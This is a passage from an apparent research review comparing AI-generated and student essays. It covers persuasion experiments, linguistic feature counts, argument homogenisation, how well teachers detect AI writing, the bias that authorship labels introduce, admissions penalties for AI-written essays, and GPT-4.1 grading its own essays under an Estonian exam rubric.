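An older experiment, run in late 2022, found no clear gain in persuasion from making a better impression. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested short messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 against messages by ordinary people. Compared with a neutral text, the generated messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the increases were 1.8 and 2.4 points. Neither difference between models and people was statistically significant.

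Yet readers rated the writers of the generated messages as more logical and better informed, and thought the human writers were more distinctive and told more stories. When the researchers asked readers in the weapons experiment who had written the message, only about 6% of those who had read a generated one thought a machine had written it. A marker with a rubric for logic and evidence might well have preferred the generated messages, but would have been wrong to conclude that they were more convincing.

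Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between people and models. The effect size was 0.02, on a scale much like Cohen's d. But the individual results varied widely, and most of the models tested are now old.

### Debates and conversations

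Models have done better in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, education, politics and a few other details, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those details, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

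The experiment is too small to tell whether the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper said they did, but *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the researchers had made a calculation error and that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details is not significant (p = 0.07).

The human debaters were members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, instead compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues and prepared in advance. After coaching, though, the experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human response speed and message length.

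That exception matters for essays because much of the AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly, and an essay with a word limit allows less of this. An essay also gives the writer no chance to find out what the reader objects to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. The experiments involved 76,977 people in total, and the results imply that the written messages alone shifted opinion by about 7 points out of 100.

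So a model that beats champion debaters in conversation won't necessarily write a more persuasive essay than a good student. None of these experiments used students' essays or texts that examiners had also marked, so they can't show whether the Passau study's generated essays would have convinced more people than the students' essays.

Examiners also have good reason not to mark by persuasion alone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people most when they packed their messages with factual claims, but that these claims were less likely to be true. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling another model to invent information brought no significant gain. But readers were evidently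 convinced by arguments that a careful examiner would have marked down.

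## What text analysis finds in generated and student essays

A computer program can count some features of an essay, such as how soon the writer repeats a word, without anyone judging the writing. The counts show how generated essays differ from student essays and give a rough check on what markers were rewarding, but they don't show which essay is better.

### Grammar and vocabulary in the Passau essays

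Herbold and colleagues measured seven features of the 270 essays that the German teachers marked.

| Feature | What the software measured | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Average run of words before the vocabulary starts to repeat | 95.7 | 75.7 | 108.9 |
| Sentence depth | Layers of grammar within a sentence | 5.72 | 6.18 | 5.94 |
| Clauses | Subordinate clauses and joined phrases | 1.81 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
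| Nominalizations | Nouns with endings such as "-ion" or "-ment" | 1.06 | 1.56 | 1.73 |
| Modals | Words such as "should", "might" and "definitely" | 10.84 | 8.97 | 6.12 |
| Epistemic markers | Phrases such as "I think" or "in my opinion" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Discourse markers | Linking words such as "because" and "however" | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

GPT-4's essays had far more nominalizations than the students' (d = 1.35). Nominalizations, which are common in academic prose, turn actions into nouns, as when "people cooperate" becomes "cooperation between people". GPT-4's vocabulary was also more varied (d = 0.60). The students used more linking words and more words and phrases that show how strongly a writer holds a view.

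The published table gives no units. Most of the figures look like averages per sentence, but the modal counts look like totals per essay, and the student essays were a third longer. If they are totals, the students used 3.2 modals per 100 words, GPT-3.5 used 3.6 and GPT-4 used 2.4, so GPT-4 still used fewer than the students but GPT-3.5 used slightly more.

These features explain very little of the variation in the teachers' marks. Marks for complexity correlated at 0.22 with nominalizations, 0.19 with clauses and 0.16 with sentence depth, while marks for vocabulary correlated at only 0.12 with lexical diversity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even nominalizations, the strongest of these features, account for less than 5% of the variation in complexity marks.

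Some of that 5% may not come from the features themselves. The correlations appear to pool all three groups of essays, so if teachers preferred GPT-4's essays for some other reason, any feature more common in those essays would correlate with higher marks. This could also explain why essays with more linking words unexpectedly tended to get slightly lower marks for logic (a correlation of −0.14). Herbold and colleagues suggest instead that the models put each argument in its own paragraph and so needed fewer linking words.

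The teachers gave GPT-3.5's essays clearly higher marks for vocabulary than the students' essays, even though GPT-3.5's vocabulary was much less varied (d = 1.06). They may have been responding to correct or formal word choice rather than to variety, and the measure of variety does not capture either of those qualities.

### Vocabulary in newer models

In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) studied newer models and a wider range of people. They paid 240 adults to answer a question from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, about whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge. Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each.

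People used an average of between 38 and 39 different words in a stretch of 50. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used between 41 and 42, GPT-4.5 used 44, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, used 45. So the newer models were further from the human average than the older ones.

These results don't show steady improvement. Participants' education ranged from high school to a doctorate, and half were native English speakers, but neither factor made a detectable difference to their scores. If the measure doesn't distinguish people with doctorates from people who stopped at high school, it probably doesn't capture much of what we mean by good writing. Kendro and colleagues note that the topic was general and that participants earned a flat fee, so some may have hurried.

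The result for GPT-3.5 also contradicts the Passau study, which found the model's vocabulary less varied than the students'. The two studies used different measures, topics and writers, any of which could explain the disagreement. Findings on linking words conflict too. According to a survey of the field, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), some studies found fewer of them in generated text, while another found heavy use of cohesive devices.

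### How the essays address their readers

In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (2024), Feng Jiang and Ken Hyland, who study academic writing, compared 145 essays by British students with 145 by GPT-4, on topics such as boxing, fox hunting and the lottery. They counted features closer to argument, searching for about 100 words and patterns that writers use to bring the reader into the text and checking each match by hand. The figures are rates per 1,000 words.

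| Device | Example from a student essay | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the reader | "we don't use our brains as much" | 6.39 | 2.20 |
| Directing the reader | "Let us consider how a professional boxer would feel" | 6.12 | 1.84 |
| Asking a question | "Should they have the right to 'buy' themselves a baby?" | 1.72 | 0.08 |
| Appealing to shared knowledge | "of course" | 1.59 | 1.28 |
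| Personal aside | "(hopefully in the near future)" | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **16.99** | **5.40** |

A typical student essay had about nine of these devices, and a typical generated essay had fewer than three. The student essays contained 134 questions, compared with six in the GPT-4 essays. This table is based on 499 mentions of the reader in the student essays, but a separate breakdown in the paper implies 799. The gap between student and generated essays is large with either figure.

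Some of these devices can help an argument. A writer can use a question to state the reader's objection before answering it, or use "let us consider" to invite the reader to look at boxing from the boxer's side. Other devices can replace an argument. One student wrote that a European law passed without British consent would "obviously" infringe sovereignty, which is the point an opponent would dispute. GPT-4 never used "obviously" or "of course" in this way, and a strict marker might count that in its favour.

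Jiang and Hyland acknowledge that more of these devices doesn't necessarily make a better essay. They still conclude that the generated essays are less persuasive, without testing this on readers. In Bai and colleagues' experiments on policy messages, readers found the human writers more distinctive, but the human messages didn't change more minds than the generated ones.

The prompt may also explain part of the gap. Jiang and Hyland say that they specified an audience, but the one prompt they print, for essays on transport, doesn't mention one. In it, they tell GPT-4 that it is "competent in academic writing" and ask for 16 persuasive essays at once. Many style guides tell academic writers to avoid addressing the reader as "you", so GPT-4 may have been following that convention. Its low counts under this prompt don't show that it can't write for a particular reader.

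The student essays are also old. One looks forward to the completion of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994. Students today might address their readers less often, or in different ways.

### Personal experience, statistics and neutral positions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment on how a model's help affects people's writing. In it, 100 American adults wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o mini, and about half of those let it write a large part of the essay.

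GPT-4o sorted the essays by position and type of argument. Heavy users of a model relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than people who wrote without one. Their essays also had half as many pronouns, and the proportion that took a neutral position was 69% higher.

This change could easily raise a mark, because many rubrics reward evidence and a statistic looks more like evidence than a story about the writer's own family. But classifying an argument as "statistical" doesn't establish that the statistic is real, and the personal story may be the only part of the essay that the writer knows to be true.

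The heavy users chose to be heavy users, so they may have had weaker opinions about money to begin with. A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had drafted in 2021 and then revised after expert feedback. They gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

The revisions were compared using software that places texts with similar meanings close together on a map. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

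A fluent revision can damage an argument. In one essay, a student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the reason now supports the opposite conclusion.

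Essays that newer models write from scratch show a milder version of the same pattern. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 1,039 short essays from Room for Debate. In this *New York Times* series, which ended in 2018, several invited writers answered each question.

On questions with two clear sides, 76% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63% of the generated ones. Few essays in either group were fully neutral (7% and 9%). The human essays more often used a specific case, such as the flooding after Hurricane Sandy, while the generated ones tended to appeal to "research" in general or to an abstract principle.

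### The same argument in many essays

Every generated essay in the Passau study began its conclusion with "In conclusion". The phrase is a good way to begin a conclusion, and repeating it becomes a fault only when someone reads the essays together, so a marker who reads one essay at a time has no reason to take off a point for it.

Studies usually measure how varied essays are by comparing each essay with every other essay on the same topic and averaging the similarities, as in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). Kim and colleagues asked more specifically how often an essay's main argument was unique. They had Gemini 3 Flash identify each essay's main argument and decide which arguments substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human judges about overlap 93% of the time.

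Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with only 3.4% of the models'. In the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made roughly that argument. Others wrote about religious purification, or about how advertising sustains an obsession that began with social changes in the 19th century.

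The contrast between 65.3% and 3.4% probably exaggerates how much more varied a class of students would be. Newspaper editors presumably invite people because they disagree with each other, whereas students in one class have had the same lessons and may well repeat the same points. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's answers to one representative argument before comparing the models, which removes any unusual answers.

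A separate comparison of supporting points doesn't depend on that choice. Among essays that made the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models' essays were also more alike in structure, and went straight from supporting a claim to proposing a solution more than twice as often as the human essays.

### Newer models and more varied prompts

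Newer models still have this problem. When Zhong and colleagues compared pairs of GRE essays by the same model on the same topic, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini were among the models whose essays were most alike in meaning. Llama 13B's essays were about as varied as people's but received by far the lowest marks. Essays can vary because they lose track of the argument as well as because they contain original ideas.

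The models that Kim and colleagues tested were about two years newer and still converged. But the two studies measured different things, so they don't show whether the problem has got better or worse.

A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that raising the temperature has no systematic effect on style, although doing so can make the content more varied.

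Prompts have more effect. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) used 1,375 student essays on two topics, car-free cities and the US Electoral College. GPT-5 mini wrote the same number from scratch and revised every student essay in three ways. GPT-5 then scored all the essays from 1 to 5 on several features.

The essays the model wrote from scratch varied little in their scores for originality of structure, with a standard deviation of 0.11 compared with 0.49 for the students' essays. Their average score was higher (2.01 compared with 1.51), so the model was consistently a little less formulaic than the typical student. The generated essays varied slightly more than the students' essays in depth of argument.

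Revision with a prompt simply to improve the essay reduced the variance in depth of argument by 47%, while a prompt asking for a stronger structure, counterarguments and rebuttals increased it by 89%. Essays with similar depth scores aren't necessarily similar in other ways, since two essays can argue equally deeply for opposite conclusions.

Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays on one question and to make the arguments as different as possible. The proportion of unique main arguments rose to 45% for GPT-5.5, 58% for Claude and 82% for Gemini, which was above the human figure. But each model typically found only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made, and was more likely to miss those that only one person had thought of.

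This remedy works because the model writes all the essays together and can make each one different from the last. Thirty students who separately ask for one essay each would not get that benefit, but they could give the model their own opinions. Kim and colleagues tested something similar by supplying a human writer's main argument, background and tone. With a different writer's details each time, an average of 18.4% of a model's supporting points were unique, less than half the human figure.

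## When markers know or suspect the source

Anyone who marks enough generated essays learns to recognize their common features, such as a balanced position and a last paragraph that starts with "In conclusion". How recognizing these features affects the marks depends on what the marker knows about the experiment.

Sometimes researchers tell the markers which essays a model wrote. A marker's dislike or admiration of machine writing can then change the marks of all the generated essays but not the student essays, so its full effect is included in the difference between the two groups' marks.

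Markers who know only that some of the essays are machine-written have to guess which ones, and they may mark down students by mistake. If a marker takes a point off every essay that looks machine-written but guesses no better than chance, students and the model lose equally on average, and the gap between their average scores stays the same. As the guesses improve, more of the penalty falls on the model. If the marker suspects anything unusually good, the best students lose points too.

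A marker who suspects nothing gives a generated essay the mark it would have got if a student had written it. The GRE raters probably suspected little or nothing. The markers at Reading were a little more suspicious, since they knew that students might use AI and flagged four of the 63 generated submissions.

### How well teachers recognise generated essays

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave each participant four argumentative essays on whether it matters more for a teacher to relate well to students or to know the subject. Eleventh-graders in Germany and Switzerland wrote two of the essays, in English, and ChatGPT wrote the other two. Each pair had one weak essay (level 2 on the 0-to-5 TOEFL scale) and one strong essay (level 4).

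The participants in the first experiment were 89 trainee teachers at a German university, who knew that half of the texts were machine-written. Those in the second were 200 teachers from an online panel, all native English speakers and most from Britain or North America. They knew only that some of the texts were machine-written. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought AI had written each kind of essay.

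| Essay | Trainees | Experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, by a student | 46.3% | 17.0% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 40.2% | 11.0% |
| Strong, by a student | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Strong, by ChatGPT | 50.0% | 64.5% |

The trainees did about as well as chance, correctly identifying 45.1% of the generated essays and 53.7% of the student essays. The experienced teachers identified only 37.8% of the generated essays but 73.0% of the student essays, mainly because they assumed that weak essays were written by students. When the essays were strong, the teachers had some ability to tell the two kinds apart, though they still mistook more than a third of the strong student essays for generated ones.

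Both groups were overconfident. On a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100% ("very sure"), the trainees rated their confidence at about 77% but were right about 49% of the time. The experienced teachers rated theirs at about 80% and were right about 55% of the time.

These hit rates depend on very few texts. The second experiment drew its student essays at random from a large collection, but both experiments used the same two ChatGPT essays. So the finding that 89% of experienced teachers took a weak generated essay for a student's is based on one essay.

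Teachers did better with two texts side by side. In *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays* (Waltzer, Cox and Heyman, 2023), 69 high-school teachers and 140 students read six pairs of short texts, each with one by a high-school student and one by ChatGPT. The student writers wrote four to six sentences by hand, under supervision, on why literature matters or what a proverb means. Teachers identified the ChatGPT text 70% of the time and students 62%, where chance would give 50%. English teachers did no better than other teachers, and people who felt sure of their answers were no more likely to be right.

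People found the better student texts slightly harder to tell from ChatGPT's. The student texts had an average grade of 85.5 in the pairs that people got right and 86.7 in the pairs they got wrong. Waltzer and colleagues had corrected the students' spelling and punctuation, which removed clues that a real marker would usually have.

A follow-up with college work had almost the same result. *Can you spot the bot?* (Waltzer, Pilegard and Heyman, 2024) used answers from a psychology exam. The 140 instructors chose correctly 70% of the time, and the 145 students did so 60% of the time.

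### Do suspected essays get lower marks?

The teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiments first guessed the source of all four essays, then saw the essays again and marked them from 1 to 7. The published regression coefficients imply these average overall marks:

| Essay | Trainees who thought it a student's | Trainees who thought it AI's | Experienced teachers who thought it a student's | Experienced teachers who thought it AI's |
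|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, by a student | 3.21 | 3.58 | 2.93 | 3.26 |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 3.59 | 2.97 | 2.56 | 2.81 |
| Strong, by a student | 4.59 | 4.84 | 4.51 | 5.13 |
| Strong, by ChatGPT | 5.27 | 5.48 | 5.90 | 5.95 |

Markers who suspected that a machine had written an essay mostly gave it slightly higher marks. The one exception was ChatGPT's weak essay, which got about 0.6 of a point less from trainees who thought a machine had written it. Among the experienced teachers, the suspected source had no significant effect on the overall mark or on the marks for language, structure and content.

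The actual source mattered more. Experienced teachers scored ChatGPT's strong essay about a point higher than strong student essays, and its weak essay a little lower than weak student essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the two ChatGPT essays may have differed more in quality than the student essays did.

None of this rules out a penalty for suspicion, because the teachers chose which essays to suspect. A teacher impressed by an essay may doubt that a 17-year-old wrote it and still give it a high mark. Even after a deduction for suspected AI use, that mark could be above average, and the table would not show the penalty.

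With poetry, the correlation seems to be reversed. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, some by writers such as Emily Dickinson and some by ChatGPT, and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. They tended to think that a human had written the poems they liked. People presumably expect more from a poet than from a school pupil, which would explain why good writing makes them suspect AI in a school essay but not in a poem. In either case, we can't tell from a correlation between guesses and marks which caused the other. This is also true of *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, whose three readers recorded a guess about each essay as they scored it.

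### Why experience weakens blinding

Familiarity with ChatGPT didn't help anyone in the two studies by Waltzer and colleagues. But both studies had finished testing by April 2023, when nobody had used ChatGPT for more than a few months, and the texts were only a few sentences long.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested some readers with far more practice. Nine freelancers read 60 non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o from the same titles. The four who didn't use language models for writing identified 56.7% of the generated articles but also wrongly suspected about half of the human ones, so they did no better than the German trainees. The five who often used models for writing or editing identified 92.7% of the generated articles and wrongly suspected only about 4% of the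 human ones.

Those five readers had received no training, and the researchers never told them which of their answers were wrong. They then read more batches, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

Five people are a small sample, and they weren't equally reliable. When the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, one of the five caught only 17% of its articles. Generated text might also be easier or harder to spot among student essays than among professional journalism. Still, Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early high scorer, and all four also did well, so luck is a less likely explanation for their results.

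Removing names from essays hides their source only if markers can't recognise it from the writing. Few teachers could have done so in early 2023. Teachers who have since read several years of ChatGPT homework, and perhaps use a model themselves, have had much more chance to learn. They may be able to identify the source of an unlabelled essay nearly as well as if it were labelled. If the Passau study were repeated today, the same essays could therefore receive different marks, even if teachers' ideas of good writing hadn't changed.

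### The same text with a different label

Researchers can measure the effect of the stated source directly by choosing the labels themselves, including false ones. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) did this with persuasive texts of about 250 words on topics such as whether social media companies should verify their users' identities. Crowdworkers read two texts on a topic, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1, and chose the one that supported the argument better.

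Without labels, the crowdworkers chose the human text 48.9% of the time and couldn't tell which text a person had written. With correct labels, they chose the human text 63.7% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, they chose it only 31.6% of the time. In both labeled conditions, the crowdworkers chose the text labeled "Human Generated" about two-thirds of the time, whether or not a person had written it.

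If these choices worked like comparisons of marks, the bell-curve formula would give a label effect of between 0.5 and 0.65 standard deviations, which is at least "medium" on Cohen's scale. A label would probably have less effect on a teacher's marks, because a crowdworker who has to choose between two equally good texts may choose by the label, especially after reading them quickly. Both texts had labels, so the figure combines any bonus for human writing with any penalty for machine writing.

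In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected ratings instead of choices, using texts closer to those in the rating studies. Their writers produced argumentative essays of 200 to 250 words on TOEFL topics. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT to edit their own drafts, and others had it write the first draft and then directed the revisions. A separate group of 786 people rated these essays, along with some short stories, from one to five stars. About half the raters knew how each writer had used ChatGPT.

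Raters scored the argumentative essays significantly lower when they knew that ChatGPT had written the first draft. Those who were confident in their own writing took off 0.32 of a star on average, and less confident raters took off 0.23. Most of the drop came from raters who knew little about ChatGPT, who took off 0.39. Knowing that ChatGPT had only edited an essay made no significant difference.

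People with more experience of models may therefore be better at recognising generated text but less bothered by it. The two findings come from different people doing different tasks, so we can't tell how they would combine in one marker.

Raters who knew that ChatGPT had written the first draft also disagreed more with each other about the same essay, presumably because some minded much more than others. If each essay has only one or two markers, a particular essay could lose a full grade even if the average penalty is small.

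Li and colleagues note that the essays ChatGPT drafted may still have been rated higher than unaided ones after disclosure. They are cautious about this comparison because the writers chose how to work.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* compares the effects of authorship and labelling more cleanly, although its texts gave advice instead of arguing a case. In that 2026 experiment, about 500 people rated texts by people and by a language model, under labels that could be true or false. The model's texts scored 0.59 of a point higher than the human ones whatever the label (d = 0.53), and an AI label lowered a text's score by 0.31 (d = 0.26). With correct labels, the model's texts would therefore still have scored higher, but by only about half as much.

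Some experiments find no penalty for an AI label. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people a story of about 200 words labelled as human-written or AI-written, or with no author line. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, although people thought the "human" stories had taken far longer to write. People with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story with an AI label.

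An experiment of that size could easily miss a small penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Ratings were consistently lower when people believed a model had been involved, by an average of 6.2% according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. Results from other experiments also conflict, which *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) attributes partly to their use of volunteers who may not represent the public.

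### Marks from partly blind studies

These results allow a rough estimate of how much suspicion could have distorted marks in studies where the markers had to guess. If a marker takes the same amount off every suspected essay, the model's lead over the students shrinks by

penalty × (share of generated essays suspected − share of student essays suspected)

The penalties in Li and colleagues' experiment, 0.23 to 0.39 of a star on a five-star scale, would be roughly half a point on the Passau scale of 0 to 6. Fleckenstein and colleagues' experienced teachers suspected that 37.8% of generated essays and 27.0% of student essays were generated. If markers guessed like these teachers and took half a point off every essay they suspected, the model's lead would shrink by only about 0.05 points. If they were as accurate as Russell and colleagues' frequent users, it would shrink by about 0.44.

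The Passau teachers, who had good reason to expect generated essays, gave GPT-4 a lead of a full point. If they disliked machine writing as much as Li and colleagues' raters did, their dislike reduced that lead, which would otherwise have been between 1.05 and 1.45 points. Admiration for ChatGPT could have created the lead, but the label experiments give little reason to expect such admiration from the average reader.

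The problem is more serious where the students scored slightly higher. The Oxford markers knew what the poetry study was about, and GPT-4 trailed by about three marks out of 100. If they suspected AI authorship in 70% of GPT-4's commentaries and 10% of the students', a five-mark penalty on each suspected commentary would explain the entire gap. The results don't show that this happened, but because the markers knew what the study was about, a three-mark deficit is weak evidence that GPT-4 wrote worse commentaries.

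The formula is only a guide because it treats suspicion as unrelated to quality, whereas experienced teachers clearly suspect strong essays more than weak ones. A penalty on suspected essays would therefore take more marks from good student writers than from poor ones, which would narrow the range of marks as well as lower the average.

### AI-written essays in university admissions

Readers' suspicions can affect who is admitted to a university. Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (September 2026) reports on 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy at an American university, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words on topics such as their background and plans for public service. Because these are personal statements, readers may care more about who wrote them than they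 would with an essay about banning phones. From 2023, applicants had to declare that they hadn't used generative AI.

Isley and colleagues identified AI writing with GPTZero, a commercial detection program. They counted an essay as AI-written only if the program classed it, with high confidence, as written mainly by AI. This standard flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so false alarms seem rare. A second program, Pangram, led to similar conclusions. The researchers could not measure how much AI writing the programs missed.

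In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants (69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of Americans). Essays had also improved since ChatGPT's release, much more in grammar, style and clarity than in content.

Yet applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay in an application was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. Most of this gap seems to reflect other differences between applicants. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for nearly 400 of them, including grades, test scores and references, the gap was 1.5 points per essay. The average AI user submitted 2.32 such essays, for a total gap of about 3.5 points.

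The 1.5-point penalty is what remained after any advantage that applicants gained from better writing. To compare essays of similar quality, the researchers also adjusted for a language model's scores of the essays, and the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the average AI user. The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the admissions office had changed its process after seeing their early results.

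The office didn't use detection software, so its staff could only have penalised AI writing that they recognised themselves. To test how well they could do this, Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers read up to 100 past essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, both on six-point scales.

The officers' 460 pairs of ratings give an AUC of 0.70, which means that if we picked one AI-written and one human essay at random, the AI-written one would be rated closer to "very likely AI" about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Teachers in both studies by Waltzer and colleagues chose correctly between two texts at the same rate. One officer gave nearly every essay the same likelihood rating, and so either could not tell them apart or perhaps did not try.

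The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected AI had written. Each step towards "very likely AI" went with a drop of 0.11 to 0.13 points, or about 0.6 points across the whole scale. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the language model's quality score and for whether AI had actually written the essay. When they adjusted for the officers' suspicions, whether AI had written the essay made no detectable difference to its rating.

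This pattern fits a dislike of machine text, but lower quality could also explain some of it. The language model's quality scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, which left about half of the variation in those ratings unexplained. If the officers disliked vague or impersonal essays, and vagueness also made them suspect AI, they would have marked suspected essays lower even without prejudice against machines. The language model also gave below-average scores to the essays that officers called "very likely AI", though the officers' scores were lower still.

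The officers gave both ratings after reading each essay, so a poor impression may have caused the suspicion. Some may also have objected to the suspected cheating rather than the text, since the programme had banned AI. The admission figures are further weakened because applicants who used AI may have differed from the others in ways the files didn't record.

An experiment by the education research group foundry10 controlled for quality by giving everyone the same text. According to Seattle's Child, 425 high-school teachers and 523 teenage applicants read an introductory paragraph from an application essay. Education Week (2024) reports that some were told the applicant had used ChatGPT for ideas and polishing, and others that a paid admissions coach had given the same help. They judged the ChatGPT user less authentic, ethical and likeable. Belief about the source clearly changed their opinion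 of the applicant, but this doesn't show that they thought the paragraph was badly written.

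## Comparisons graded by machines instead of people

Human marking is slow. In Estonia, two people mark every final-year school essay, and a third joins them if their scores differ by more than 30%. For the 7,672 students who took the exam in 2024, that meant more than 15,000 readings. A language model can do similar work cheaply. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* that scoring 781 ninth-grade essays on nine criteria with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

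To compare student and generated essays this way, a researcher sends the grading model the task, the rubric and one essay, and asks for a score. The researcher repeats this for every essay, then compares the two groups' average scores.

The main risk is circularity, because the training that teaches models to produce text people rate highly also affects which texts the models score highly. If models tend to write balanced essays with clear signposts, a machine grader may reward those features more than an experienced teacher would.

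### Full marks in Estonia

Karjus and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 as a writer. The task came from a 2024 trial of the school-leaving exam, in which 764 twelfth-graders wrote argumentative essays of about 400 words in Estonian. The rubric has nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the essay task, two source texts on free speech and minorities, and the rubric rewritten as writing advice. It wrote 20 essays, which they then had the same model grade. Nineteen got 27 points, and one got 26 because of spelling errors.

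| Essays | Average from human markers | Average from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 13.95 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | not marked | 26.95 |

The generated essays, graded by GPT-4.1, scored 13 points higher than the student essays graded by people. But GPT-4.1 gave the student essays about 4.25 points more than people did, so about a third of that gap comes from changing the grader. When GPT-4.1 graded both groups, the gap was 8.75 points.

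That is still a big lead on a 27-point scale, but we don't know what human markers would have given the 20 essays. If GPT-4.1 marked them above human markers by the same margin as it did the students' essays, people would have given them about 22.7, but the margin could have been larger for its own writing. The human markers gave full marks only nine times in 1,528 readings, and never twice to the same essay.

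A different machine grader could have changed the result. Gemini 2 Flash scored the same student essays only 1.7 points above the human average. On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7 points too high on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.7 points too low, and o4-mini had no average bias. An older comparison, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), found that ChatGPT gave lower scores than human raters. In Estonia, changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model. A stricter prompt for the twelfth-grade essays only reduced GPT-4.1's overscoring from 4.7 points to 4.3.

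The writing advice helps explain the perfect scores. For example, an essay gets full marks for its conclusion only if it answers the problem posed in the introduction and restates the main points in different words. GPT-4.1 had advice like this for every criterion. The rubric also penalises factual errors, which the Passau scales didn't, but a model that writes something false may well miss the error when it grades.

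The students had less reason to try hard because this was only a trial. A few wrote just the title or a poem and scored zero, and the researchers kept those scores in the average. Karjus and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison of machine and student ability, because the students wrote under time pressure and GPT-4.1 had instructions to satisfy each part of the rubric. The experiment does show that GPT-4.1 could write essays that meet this rubric, at least when GPT-4.1 does the grading.

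### How closely machine graders match experts

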